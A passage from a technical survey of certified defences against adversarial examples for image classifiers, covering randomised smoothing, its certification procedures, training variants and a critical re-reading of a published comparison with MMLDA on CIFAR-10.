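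For other networks, g may be much more robust than the certificate shows. One example is a base classifier on the real line that returns −1 between −0.61 and 0.61 and +1 everywhere else. With σ = 1, about 54% of the noisy copies of the point 0 land outside the interval, so g returns +1 with a certified radius of only 0.1. But no change to the input can alter this answer, because moving away from 0 makes noisy copies less likely to land in the interval. Cohen and colleagues use this construction to show that the certified radius can be arbitrarily small when the true one is infinite. An attack that fails beyond the certified radius therefore does not contradict the theorem.

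### PREDICT: taking the vote

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their procedure for labelling an image, PREDICT, works as follows:

1. Make n noisy copies of the image and label each one with the base classifier.
2. Count the votes for the top two classes, n_A and n_B.
3. Test whether a fair coin tossed n_A + n_B times could plausibly give so uneven a split. If a split at least that uneven has a probability of α or less, return the top class. Otherwise abstain.

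PREDICT then returns a label other than g(x) with probability at most α, usually set to 0.001. When only two classes receive votes, PREDICT returns the leader only if it has at least 67 votes out of 100, about 55% of 1,000, or about 52% of 10,000. Otherwise it abstains because the sample is too small to identify the winner, and using more copies usually fixes this. An experiment described in the next section used only 55 copies.

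Cohen and colleagues measured the effect of n on photographs from ImageNet, with σ = 0.25. The last column follows from the others.

| Noisy copies | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Accuracy on answered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% | 70% |

Raising the number of noisy copies per image from 100 to 10,000 cut the abstention rate by eleven percentage points; about four of those points became right answers and seven became wrong ones. Votes are often close on images that the smoothed classifier gets wrong, so with only 100 copies it abstains on some images it would otherwise misclassify. Using 100 copies also takes 0.15 seconds per image, compared with 15 seconds for 10,000.

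These low abstention rates are for unaltered images. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker who stays inside the certified radius can still push the vote close to a tie and make PREDICT abstain. In the example with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, a change of length 0.6 is inside the radius of 0.64 but may leave the top class with only 53% of the votes. The label of g stays the same, but PREDICT with 100 copies would almost always abstain.

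A stricter certificate could rule out forced abstention. To guarantee that the top class keeps at least 75% of the votes, enough for 100 copies to produce an answer about 97% of the time, the change must be shorter than 0.5 × (1.28 − 0.67) ≈ 0.30. This is less than half the usual guaranteed radius. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, and forced abstention is one way a certified classifier can still be insecure.

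### CERTIFY: finding the radius

CERTIFY returns a label together with a radius. It has two stages, because choosing the winner and measuring its lead on the same sample would bias the measurement:

1. Label a small sample of noisy copies, usually 100, and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Label a large new sample, usually 100,000, and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower bound on p_A that holds with probability at least 1 − α.
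4. If the lower bound is above one half, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise abstain.

Suppose again that σ = 0.5 and 90% of copies vote for the candidate. With 100,000 copies, the lower bound is 0.897 and the certified radius is 0.63, close to the true 0.64. With 100 copies, the lower bound is 0.775 and the radius is 0.38.

CERTIFY treats every vote against the candidate as a vote for a single rival. Cohen and colleagues chose this because most of the remaining votes usually do go to one class, but it makes CERTIFY abstain on some images that the theorem could certify. If the votes split 45%, 30% and 25%, PREDICT with 1,000 copies would return the first class, and the theorem would allow a radius of 0.10 at σ = 0.5. CERTIFY abstains because the candidate has less than half the votes, and taking more samples doesn't help. An abstention from CERTIFY therefore doesn't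 always mean, as it does in PREDICT, that the vote counts of the top two classes were too close to separate.

Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the lower bound on p_A is about 0.99993, so the certified radius is at most 3.8σ. This limit grows very slowly with the number of samples. On CIFAR-10, certifying one image took 15 seconds on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, or about 42 hours for the whole test set.

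Each certificate is statistical and has at most a 0.1% chance of being false. Over 10,000 images, at most ten certificates would be false on average, which is 0.1 percentage points of certified accuracy. Cohen and colleagues corrected their certified accuracies for this in an ImageNet test and found a negligible difference.

### Training on noisy images

The theorem holds for any base classifier f, but the certificate is useful only if f labels most noisy copies of an image correctly. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical L2 length of 27.7, more than fifty times the conventional budget, and an ordinary network mislabels most of these noisy images because it was not trained on any like them. Cohen and colleagues therefore train the base classifier on images with fresh Gaussian noise. Minimising cross-entropy on these images approximately maximises the probability that f labels noisy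 copies correctly. Training with a different σ from the one used in the vote lowers certified accuracy, and too little noise in training seems to do more harm than too much.

The table gives certified accuracy for 110-layer residual networks on the full CIFAR-10 test set, with α = 0.001 and 100,000 copies per image. An image counts only if CERTIFY returns the correct label and certifies at least the stated L2 radius. The second column gives the sampling limit, 3.8σ.

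| σ | Largest possible radius | Clean accuracy | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.46 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 1.91 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 3.81 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 14% |

A larger σ makes larger radii possible because R is proportional to σ, but it also obscures more of the image. Clean accuracy falls from 83% to 47% as σ increases, while ordinary networks reach about 95%. The certified accuracies usually quoted for this method are 61%, 43%, 32% and 22% at radii of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0, but these use the best σ for each radius, and no single network achieves all four.

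Part of the loss in clean accuracy comes from abstentions. Salman and colleagues report that CERTIFY abstained on 8.0% of images for the network with the best certified accuracy at radius 0.25, on 15.2% for the one at 0.5, and on 29.5% for the one used at radii of 1.0 and above. The last network, which has σ = 1.00, labelled 47% of images correctly and about 23.5% incorrectly, so its accuracy on the images it labelled was about 67%.

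In *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) proved that some classification tasks that a network can learn perfectly become impossible to learn perfectly once the classifier is smoothed. For example, one class may occupy a small region surrounded by another class. If most noisy copies of an input from that region fall outside it, the vote goes to the surrounding class, even when the base classifier is right everywhere.

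They also found that above a certain noise level, a network trained on noisy images can no longer fit every labelling of its training set. This limits accuracy but also reduces overfitting, so training accuracy becomes a better guide to test accuracy. The proofs show that accuracy can fall, but they don't predict by how much on CIFAR-10.

Gao and colleagues separately tested training on noisy images and voting, which researchers usually combine. Training alone made networks more robust to attack, but voting was ineffective without it. Much of the practical robustness therefore comes from the training, while voting makes the proof possible.

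### Attacking the smoothed classifier during training

Noise training prepares the network for random changes but not for the attacker's choice. Salman and colleagues added adversarial training, with an attack aimed at the smoothed classifier instead of the base classifier. The vote itself is hard to attack with gradients, since a small change in the image usually leaves every individual vote as it was. They replaced the votes with the base classifier's probabilities F and averaged these over the noise. The attack looks for the x′ within the L2 budget that maximises

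−log E_ε[ F(x′ + ε)_y ],

where y is the correct class. Cohen and colleagues had tried a similar formula with the logarithm inside the average, and their attack was not effective. That version looks for an image on which the base classifier errs despite the noise, whereas the attacker only needs the average to be wrong. The same distinction between averaging predictions and averaging losses arose in the attacks on Bayesian networks.

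The attacker estimates the average from m noisy copies and follows its gradient with PGD. Against the networks of Cohen and colleagues, the attack with m = 1 was weaker than ordinary PGD on the base classifier. It grew stronger as m increased, up to about 128, and accuracy under attack fell closer to the certified accuracy. Salman and colleagues also tried estimating the gradient from the network's outputs alone. These estimates have no systematic error, but the attack was weak, probably because they varied too much.

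Each training step then has four parts:

1. Draw between one and eight noise patterns for each training image.
2. Use them to attack the current smoothed classifier for two to ten steps.
3. Add the same noise patterns to the attacked image.
4. Train the base classifier on the resulting noisy images with the correct label.

The proof still comes from running CERTIFY on the finished network, not from adversarial training. A weak attack during training could therefore lower certified accuracy, but it could not make a certificate false. With MMLDA, by contrast, a weak attack inflated the reported robustness.

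The table compares certified accuracy at each radius. The networks in the last row were also pre-trained on a version of ImageNet with smaller images, and trained on 500,000 extra images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had labelled.

| Training | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only (Cohen and colleagues) | 61% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 10% |
| Noise and attack (Salman and colleagues) | 73% | 58% | 48% | 38% | 24% |
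| The same, with more data | 81% | 63% | 52% | 37% | 25% |

Training with the attack raised certified accuracy by 12 to 16 points at the first four radii. Salman and colleagues chose the best network for each radius from a large grid of training settings, which favours their results slightly, but with 10,000 test images this selection is unlikely to explain so large a gain. Their networks' certified accuracy was also higher than the accuracy Cohen and colleagues' networks kept under the new attack.

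Adversarial training of the base classifier, with or without noise, gave noticeably lower certified accuracy than training against attacks on the smoothed classifier. A larger attack budget during training lowered certified accuracy at small radii and raised it at large ones. For the networks in the second row, CERTIFY also abstained far less often, on 1.7% of images at a radius of 0.25 and 5.8% at 1.0, compared with 8.0% and 29.5% for networks trained with noise alone.

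More data helped mainly at small radii, raising certified accuracy by eight points at 0.25 and by about zero at 1.0. This fits the explanation that robust networks need more examples than accurate ones, but it also suggests that something other than data limits accuracy at large radii. A likely cause is noise that hides the object in the picture.

### The limit for L∞ budgets

An L2 certificate also covers an L∞ budget of ε if its radius is at least ε√3,072. This conversion works well for small budgets. A budget of 2/255 requires an L2 radius of 0.435, and Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of test images at that radius with a network that was 86.2% accurate on clean images. The best earlier methods in their comparison, some of them designed for L∞, certified about 64%.

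Covering the conventional budget of 8/255 requires a certified radius of 1.74. At 1.75, noise training certifies 10% of images, no more than a classifier that gives every image the same label. The attack-trained networks certify 24%, which is a meaningful guarantee but well below the 50.0% accuracy that the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept under seven-step PGD. The gap overstates how much less robust the smoothed networks are, because 24% is a lower bound on their accuracy under attack, while 50.0% is an upper bound for the adversarially trained network.

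Much of the difficulty comes from proving more than the L∞ budget requires. An L2 certificate of radius 1.74 must also cover an attacker who switches any three pixel values from 0 to 1 (√3 ≈ 1.73), which an L∞ budget of 8/255 does not allow.

In 2020, Greg Yang and colleagues and, independently, Kumar and colleagues proved that using a different kind of noise cannot remove the problem. Kumar and colleagues showed that if the noise is drawn independently for each pixel value, the largest certifiable L∞ radius at a fixed noise level shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of pixel values. Yang and colleagues proved a similar limit for any method that uses only how often each label occurs under noise. Neither result rules out a better certificate that also uses other information about the network.

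Higher resolution doesn't overcome the limit either, although it helps in the L2 norm. Cohen and colleagues note that doubling an image's height and width allows twice as much noise for the same visible content, because averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise. The certified L2 radius doubles, but the image has four times as many pixel values, so √d doubles too and the L∞ radius stays the same.

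### Removing the noise before classifying

In 2020, Salman and colleagues proposed denoised smoothing, which cleans the noisy copies before the network labels them. A denoiser D turns each copy back into something like an ordinary picture, so an ordinary pretrained classifier f can label it for the vote. The theorem still applies because it allows any base classifier, including the combination f(D(x + ε)).

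In 2022, Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models learn to predict the noise in a noisy picture, and they generate pictures by removing noise in many small steps. The method picks the step whose noise level matches σ, runs the model once to get a noise prediction ε̂, and subtracts that from the noisy copy. Running the model once is much faster than going through all the steps and avoids accumulating their errors.

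Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, studied what the denoiser leaves behind. If ε is the true noise, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the denoised picture is

x + σ(ε − ε̂),

so every error in the prediction remains in the picture, multiplied by σ. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between original and denoised pictures grew steadily with σ. The classifier then receives pictures unlike those it trained on.

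Carlini and colleagues had already fine-tuned the classifier on images that were given random noise and then denoised. Hedayatnia and colleagues also start with random noise, but they adjust it with a gradient step that raises the classifier's loss after denoising, then fine-tune the classifier on the denoised result. The gradient step changes the noise and not the image. All three rows below use a 110-layer residual network. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 500 test images, using 10,000 noisy copies of each.

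| Classifier after the diffusion model | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, unchanged | 61.4% | 45.2% | 30.6% | 23.0% |
| Fine-tuned on random noise | 69.6% | 57.0% | 48.8% | 42.8% |
| Fine-tuned on chosen noise | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |

The unchanged classifier does about as well as the noise-trained networks of 2019, so a good denoiser can replace noise training but does not improve on it here. Most of the improvement comes from fine-tuning. Switching from random to chosen noise adds 3.8 points at a radius of 1.0, but with 500 images each figure has a sampling error of about four points either way.

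Hedayatnia and colleagues claim the best results at radii of 0.75 and 1.0. Their 46.6% at 1.0 is well above the 40% that Salman and colleagues reached with unlabelled data in 2019, but their 69.6% at 0.25 is well below Salman's 81%. In 2024, Chen and colleagues also reported higher certified accuracy than Hedayatnia and colleagues at small radii. They used a diffusion model itself as the classifier and reached above 80% at 0.25 and above 70% at 0.5, without additional data.

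### Choosing the noise for each image

Some images remain recognisable under far more noise than others, so a single σ does not suit them all. However, the proof assumes that σ stays the same when the attacker changes the image. If σ is chosen separately for each image, the attacker's changes can also alter σ, and the proof no longer applies.

In 3,072 dimensions, noise with σ = 0.50 has a typical length of 27.7, varying by about 0.35 from one draw to the next, while noise with σ = 0.51 has a typical length of 28.3. The two are fairly easy to tell apart, so a base classifier could, in the worst case, give them different labels. Súkeník and colleagues showed in 2021 that σ can therefore vary only very slowly from image to image, so varying it gains little.

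Lyu and colleagues found a way around this in 2024. Their classifier looks at the image twice, with separate noise each time. It uses the first look to decide which parts of the image are relevant and the second to classify them. The two looks together reveal as much as a single one with noise level σ, where

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂².

Two looks at the image with σ₁ = σ₂ = 0.71 thus give the same guarantee as one look with σ = 0.5. Because the first look requires extra noise in the second, the method helps only if masking irrelevant pixels raises accuracy by more than the extra noise lowers it. Masking is particularly useful against L∞ attacks, because a change of a given L∞ size has a smaller L2 norm when fewer pixel values remain.

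### Average certified radius

Many papers summarise a smoothed classifier by its average certified radius, the mean over all test images, counting the radius as zero where the classifier is wrong or abstains. Sun and colleagues criticised this measure in 2024 because a useless classifier can get an arbitrarily high score. With 10,000 noisy copies, a classifier that always predicts "cat" certifies a radius of 3.2σ on the 10% of CIFAR-10 images that are cats, for an average of 0.32σ. Raising σ to 10 brings the average to 3.2. The same trick works on MNIST, where the best average that Hedayatnia and colleagues report is 2.886.

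The average also gives more weight to gains on easy images. Raising a vote share from 60% to 70% adds 0.27σ to the radius, while raising one from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.76σ. A training method can therefore improve its average by neglecting difficult images and making the votes on easy ones nearly unanimous. Reporting certified accuracy at stated radii avoids both problems, provided that the paper also gives clean accuracy.

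### Certified accuracies reported in 2026

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, measured in the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all pixel values. With Laplace noise, certified accuracy is 84.3% at a radius of 0.5 and 76.1% at 3.0. The best earlier method in its comparison, which uses uniform noise, falls from 69.8% to 29.2% over the same range.

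These numbers are not comparable with the L2 results above, because a change with an L1 length of 3.0 has an L2 length of at most 3.0 and usually far less, which makes an L1 guarantee easier to give. The method replaces most of the sampling with a calculation that passes the noise through a locally linear approximation of the network. The theorem, however, requires a true lower bound on p_A for the network itself, so the radii are only estimates unless the calculation also bounds the error of the approximation. The very slow decline from 84.3% to 76.1% is a reason to check them by sampling or attack.

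*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) reports results on the 2,021-image version of CIFAR-10.1, a separate test set for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Plain Gaussian smoothing gave 87.3% of the images a positive certified radius. It classified 39.1% of the images correctly with a certified radius above 0.3, 24.0% above 0.5 and 11.9% above 0.7.

In the same table, the results for smoothing with an added filter vary widely with the method of calculation. Three joint calculations certified between 17.1% and 17.6% of images beyond 0.5, less than smoothing without the filter. A fourth calculation, which substitutes a conditional probability, gave 44.1%.

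## An experiment that compares the defences on the same networks

The results so far for MMLDA and randomised smoothing come from different networks, attacks and norms, so they don't show which defence keeps more accuracy. Mitros, Pakrashi and Mac Namee (2020), in *Ramifications of Approximate Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning*, tested both on CIFAR-10 with the same architecture and attack settings, and concluded that smoothing performed best and MMLDA second. With an ordinary network under attack, accuracy was 62.65% for smoothing and 45.71% for MMLDA, but the smoothed network gave no prediction for 27.75% of the images. Mitros and colleagues do not state whether the 62.65% is a share of all images or only of those that received a prediction. If it is only of those that received a prediction, the two defences classified almost the same number of images correctly.

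### Networks, attack and defences

Mitros and colleagues mainly tested whether Bayesian networks detect pictures unlike the ones they trained on. They compared a plain wide residual network, WideResNet-28-10, with two Bayesian versions of it, MC-Dropout (the Monte Carlo dropout described earlier) and SWAG. SWAG estimates a distribution from the weights a network passes through during training, then averages the predictions of weight settings drawn from it. In a separate test on unfamiliar pictures, SWAG gave the best balance between detecting them and classifying ordinary ones.

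The researchers tested each network with no defence and with three defences: top-k, randomised smoothing and MMLDA. Top-k keeps only the k largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero. Randomised smoothing used noise with σ = 0.56, 55 noisy copies per image and α = 0.001. The attack was untargeted PGD with ε = 0.1 and ten steps of 0.01. The table gives the published accuracies, with abstention rates in brackets as a share of the whole test set.

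| Network | Test images | No defence | Top-k | Randomised smoothing | MMLDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Clean | 95.06% | 94.52% | 86.25% (13.00%) | 95.18% |
| MC-Dropout | Clean | 96.22% | 94.43% | 86.98% (13.39%) | 95.21% |
| SWAG | Clean | 96.53% | 91.73% | 79.68% (20.32%) | 91.30% |
| Plain | Attacked | 1.15% | 11.41% | 62.65% (27.75%) | 45.71% |
| MC-Dropout | Attacked | 1.94% | 7.28% | 88.85% (17.98%) | 47.90% |
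| SWAG | Attacked | 0.55% | 0.79% | 36.80% (20.97%) | 47.95% |

Without a defence, the accuracy of all three networks fell below 2%. Averaging over weight settings gave practically no protection, which agrees with what Feng and colleagues found in 2024 with MC-Dropout and three other Bayesian methods. Top-k helped the plain network a little but hardly helped SWAG. Accuracy was between 45% and 48% on every network with MMLDA, and ranged from 36.80% to 88.85% with smoothing.

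Top-k and MMLDA were each tested on the plain and MC-Dropout networks, and only one of these four combinations has higher clean accuracy than the same network without a defence, by 0.12 points. Mitros and colleagues nevertheless write that the two defences seem to have a positive effect on clean accuracy for these networks. With SWAG, each defence lowers clean accuracy by about five points.

### Accuracy over which images?

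Accuracy and abstention cannot add up to more than 100% if both are shares of the test set. For MC-Dropout with smoothing under attack, they add up to 88.85 + 17.98 = 106.83%, so that accuracy cannot be over all inputs. For the same network on clean inputs, they add up to 100.37%, which is too high to be explained by rounding. Since both sums are too high, a single misprint is an unlikely explanation.

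If accuracy is instead measured only over answered inputs, the smoothed plain network, which answered 100 − 27.75 = 72.25% of the attacked images, got 62.65% of those right. That is 0.7225 × 0.6265 = 45.3% of all the attacked images. The table shows the results for attacked images under both readings.

| Network | Defence | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Smoothing, if accuracy is over answered inputs | 45.3% | 27.0% | 27.75% |
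| | Smoothing, if accuracy is over all inputs | 62.65% | 9.6% | 27.75% |
| | MMLDA | 45.7% | 54.3% | 0% |
| MC-Dropout | Smoothing, if accuracy is over answered inputs | 72.9% | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| | Smoothing, if accuracy is over all inputs | impossible | | |
| | MMLDA | 47.9% | 52.1% | 0% |
| SWAG | Smoothing, if accuracy is over answered inputs | 29.1% | 49.9% | 21.0% |
| | Smoothing, if accuracy is over all inputs | 36.8% | 42.2% | 21.0% |
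| | MMLDA | 47.95% | 52.05% | 0% |

If smoothing's reported accuracy covers only the images it answers, smoothing and MMLDA get about the same number of images right on the plain network under attack, since the 0.4-point gap is within sampling error for 10,000 images. Smoothing makes half as many errors because it refuses to classify many of the images it might have got wrong. But on clean images, the smoothed plain network gets only 0.87 × 0.8625 = 75.0% of all images right, compared with 95.2% for MMLDA.

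If accuracy is calculated over all inputs, smoothing does much better than MMLDA on the plain network, with a share of correct answers 17 points higher and less than a fifth as many errors. With SWAG, MMLDA gives more correct answers whether accuracy is calculated over all inputs or only answered ones. Smoothing abstained on a fifth of the images there and, if only answered inputs count, still made nearly as many errors as MMLDA. The published ranking therefore doesn't hold for every network under either calculation.

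The clean results are hard to reconcile with either reading. Accuracy and abstention add up to 99.25% for the plain network, 100.37% for MC-Dropout and 100.00% for SWAG. If SWAG's 79.68% is a share of all inputs, the smoothed network answered 7,968 noisy images without a mistake, although SWAG without noise or a defence gets 3.47% of clean images wrong. If it is a share of answered inputs, accuracy happens to equal coverage to two decimal places, and the two are also within a percentage point of each other for the other networks. Someone may have entered coverage in place of accuracy for SWAG, but that is a guess.

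A comparison with Cohen and colleagues' results also favours the answered-inputs reading. They labelled 66% of clean test images correctly with σ = 0.50. Labelling 86.25% correctly with slightly more noise and only 55 copies would be a remarkable improvement, so 75.0% is easier to believe. The answered-inputs reading is also the only one that all six smoothing results allow, so it is probably right. The code that Mitros and colleagues announced with the paper should show which number they divided by to calculate accuracy.

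### How 55 votes decide

PREDICT abstains when the vote is too close. With 55 copies and only two classes receiving votes, the leading class needs at least 41 votes. A fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 41 to 14 with probability 0.00036, which is below the limit of 0.001. For 40 to 15, the probability is 0.00102, just above the limit.

The leading class therefore needs about three quarters of the votes, even though the smoothed classifier chooses whichever class has the most. If 65% of all possible noisy copies of an image would go to one class and the rest to another, PREDICT returns a class only about 9% of the time. At 75%, it returns one about 60% of the time. With thousands of copies, it would almost always identify the leading class in both cases.

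If the votes spread over several classes, the leading class can win with a smaller share, because the test compares only the top two. For example, a class with 30 votes wins against a runner-up with 8 when the other 17 votes are scattered.

Some of the refusals in the experiment thus come from the small sample. Mitros and colleagues mention that smoothing could do better with more prediction time. More copies would turn some refusals into right answers and others into wrong ones, as in the ImageNet test described earlier, so the abstention rates of 13% to 28% depend partly on the number of copies used.

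They also describe α = 0.001 as the probability that the answer will be wrong. But α limits only the chance of reporting a different label from the smoothed classifier's own, and that label may be wrong. If the reported figures cover only the inputs that were answered, 13.75% of the plain network's answers on clean images were wrong, more than a hundred times α.

### No guarantee at this budget

Smoothing can come with a proof, but not for attacks of this size. The largest possible certificate from 55 copies requires all 55 votes to agree. The lower bound on the leading class's true share is then

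0.001^(1/55) ≈ 0.882,

and the certified L2 radius is

R = 0.56 × Φ⁻¹(0.882) ≈ 0.56 × 1.185 ≈ 0.66.

If ε = 0.1 is an L∞ budget on pixel values from 0 to 1, the attack may change an image by an L2 length of up to

0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.54,

more than eight times that radius. The ratio is the same on any other pixel scale, provided that σ and ε use the same one.

The attack can exceed a length of 0.66 without using its whole budget. One step of 0.01 on every pixel value has a length of 0.55, so two steps in the same direction are enough. Even if each step moved every value up or down at random, ten steps would typically produce a change with a length of about 1.75.

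Beyond the certified radius, the theorem does not rule out the leading class losing almost all its votes. A change of 5.54 can lower Φ⁻¹ of that class's share by as much as 5.54/0.56 ≈ 9.9. For a class that starts with 99.9% of the votes, Φ⁻¹ of the share is 3.09, so in the worst case it would end with practically none.

The smoothed networks' accuracy under attack, like MMLDA's, is therefore an empirical upper bound on robust accuracy, which a better attack could lower. The base classifier was probably far from the theorem's worst case, but the theorem can't be used to measure how far.

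### How strong was the attack?

The size of the attack is uncertain because Mitros and colleagues give ε without a norm or a pixel scale. The norm is probably L∞, since they cite the PGD of Mądry and colleagues, which limits that norm. The missing scale matters more, because networks often receive rescaled pixel values. It is common to divide each value by its standard deviation, and for CIFAR-10 one unit on that scale is about a quarter of the full pixel range.

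| Scale on which ε and σ are measured | ε = 0.1 in steps of 1/255 | σ = 0.56 on the scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 25.5 | 0.56 |
| −1 to 1 | 12.75 | 0.28 |
| Standard deviation of 1 | about 6 | about 0.14 |

The budget could thus be three times the conventional 8/255 or somewhat below it. The smoothed plain network's clean accuracy of 75.0% is closer to the 77% that Cohen and colleagues reached with σ = 0.25, on the pixel scale from 0 to 1, than to their 66% with σ = 0.50. This suggests that the pixels were rescaled and the attack was the smaller of the two. The evidence is weak because the networks differed and the wide residual network may cope better with noise.

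The attack's ten steps of 0.01 add up to exactly ε, so it has no extra steps to correct a wrong move. The same was true of the basic iterative method in the 2018 tests of MMLDA. The attack defeated the undefended networks, but a defence that makes gradients small or noisy is much harder to attack.

It is also unclear which classifier the attack targeted. Mitros and colleagues mention an "adversarially corrupted test set", which could be one set computed on an undefended network and reused for every defence, or a new set for each. Reusing one set would test only whether the perturbations transfer, which is a much weaker test. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network was 36 points more accurate on transferred perturbations than when it was attacked directly.

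An attack on randomised smoothing also has to target either the base classifier or the vote. Salman and colleagues needed to average over many noisy copies to attack the vote strongly, and Mitros and colleagues don't mention doing this.

The MC-Dropout result is the best reason to suspect that the attack was weak. If the results cover only the inputs that the smoothed network answered, the attack changed them as follows.

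| Smoothed MC-Dropout network | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 75.3% | 11.3% | 13.4% |
| Attacked images | 72.9% | 9.1% | 18.0% |

The attack on smoothed MC-Dropout reduced right answers by only 2.5 points. It also reduced wrong answers, which an attack designed to cause errors should not do, so it mostly produced refusals. Accuracy on answered inputs rose from 86.98% to 88.85%. The same attack reduced right answers by about 30 points on the smoothed plain network and about 34 on smoothed SWAG. MC-Dropout and smoothing may work unusually well together, but dropout also makes the gradient random, and an attack with so few steps is poorly suited to handling that randomness.

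The experiment gives every defence the same attack settings, but this doesn't make the attack equally strong against each of them. The results are good evidence that undefended Bayesian networks fail, because a successful attack proves that a network is vulnerable. They are much weaker evidence for ranking the defences, because the attack may have failed against each one for a different reason.

### Which version of MMLDA?

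Mitros and colleagues call their third defence MMLDA but cite Pang and colleagues' later paper, *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, which proposes the Max-Mahalanobis centre (MMC) loss as a replacement for MMLDA. Mitros and colleagues describe computing centres for the features of the penultimate layer, which fits either method because both fix the same class centres. They also mention a "variance of value 10". This is probably the length of 10 that Pang and colleagues gave their centres, which puts the centres 14.9 apart. If it is the squared length instead, the centres are only 4.7 apart.

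In Pang and colleagues' own tests at 8/255, ten untargeted PGD steps left MMLDA with 16.5% accuracy and the MMC loss with 36.0%. The 45.71% here is above both but closer to the second, so the MMC loss is somewhat more likely to be the method tested. The wider network, the uncertain budget and the smaller steps relative to that budget could also explain the gap. If the attack used the ordinary softmax cross-entropy, it may also have stalled on either method because of the vanishing gradient described earlier.

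### Spotting attacked images by their entropy

A network that mislabels attacked images would still be useful if it was visibly unsure about them, since it could then refuse to answer. Mitros and colleagues measured uncertainty by the entropy of the ten class probabilities,

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₁₀ log p₁₀).

With natural logarithms, H is 2.30 when all ten classes are equally likely. It is 0.33 when two classes have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and only 0.008 when they have 0.999 and 0.001.

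They then calculated the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image has higher entropy than a randomly chosen clean one. It is 100% for perfect detection and 50% for random guessing.

| Defence | Plain | MC-Dropout | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.67% | 36.54% | 73.81% |
| Top-k | 99.83% | 99.83% | 98.90% |
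| MMLDA | 53.15% | 85.65% | 70.38% |
| Randomised smoothing | 62.68% | 57.06% | 48.29% |

The undefended plain network had an AUC far below 50%, so it was usually more confident about attacked images than about clean ones. This happened because PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, which drives the probability of a wrong class towards 1. A rule that rejected uncertain images would mainly have rejected clean ones. Reversing the rule to reject very confident predictions would raise the AUC to 86.33%, but it would also reject the clearest clean images, and an attacker could evade it by stopping the attack as soon as the label changed.

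Top-k shows the opposite pattern. With the plain network, it labelled only 11.41% of attacked images correctly, close to the 10% expected from guessing, yet entropy separated attacked from clean images almost perfectly. The attack apparently changed images so that the network gave no class a much higher probability than the others. A rule that refused high-entropy images could have caught nearly all of them. However, the attack was designed only to cause errors, and an attacker who knew about the rule could also try to lower the entropy.

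Detection improved dramatically with Top-k on all three networks and with MMLDA on the first two. Mitros and colleagues write that it does so with the defences in general, but with SWAG the AUC fell slightly under MMLDA and dropped to about chance under smoothing. Without a defence, SWAG had the highest AUC of the three networks, 73.81%, but the attacked image still had lower entropy than the clean one in about one pair out of four.

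The same measure gave different results when the plain network had to separate CIFAR-10 images from natural pictures in CIFAR-100, SVHN (house numbers) and LSUN (bedroom scenes).

| Defence on the plain network | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.27% | 89.72% | 88.83% |
| Top-k | 90.59% | 91.20% | 92.42% |
| MMLDA | 99.87% | 99.74% | 99.93% |
| Randomised smoothing | 62.91% | 42.62% | 61.94% |

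MMLDA's near-perfect results are surprising, because its formula gives a class a probability of almost 1 when a feature lies far beyond that class's centre. Unfamiliar pictures evidently produced features between the centres more often than beyond them. The CIFAR-100 result is worth replicating, since those pictures resemble CIFAR-10's and Mitros and colleagues found elsewhere in the study that such overlap makes detection harder. With SWAG, MMLDA instead lowered the AUC on CIFAR-100 from 91.89% to 79.78%.

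On attacked images, the same MMLDA network scored 53.15%, barely better than chance. Recognising strange pictures therefore did not help it recognise adversarial ones, whose features an attacker can move towards the centre of a wrong class.

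## Attacks designed against a particular defence

In the comparison by Mitros and colleagues, MMLDA and randomised smoothing kept much of their accuracy under an attack that reduced the accuracy of undefended networks to less than 2%. Either the defences had removed most of the adversarial perturbations, or the attack had failed to find perturbations that were still there. An adaptive attack, designed for one particular defence, can often show which explanation is right. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis has shown to be ineffective.

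### Gradient masking

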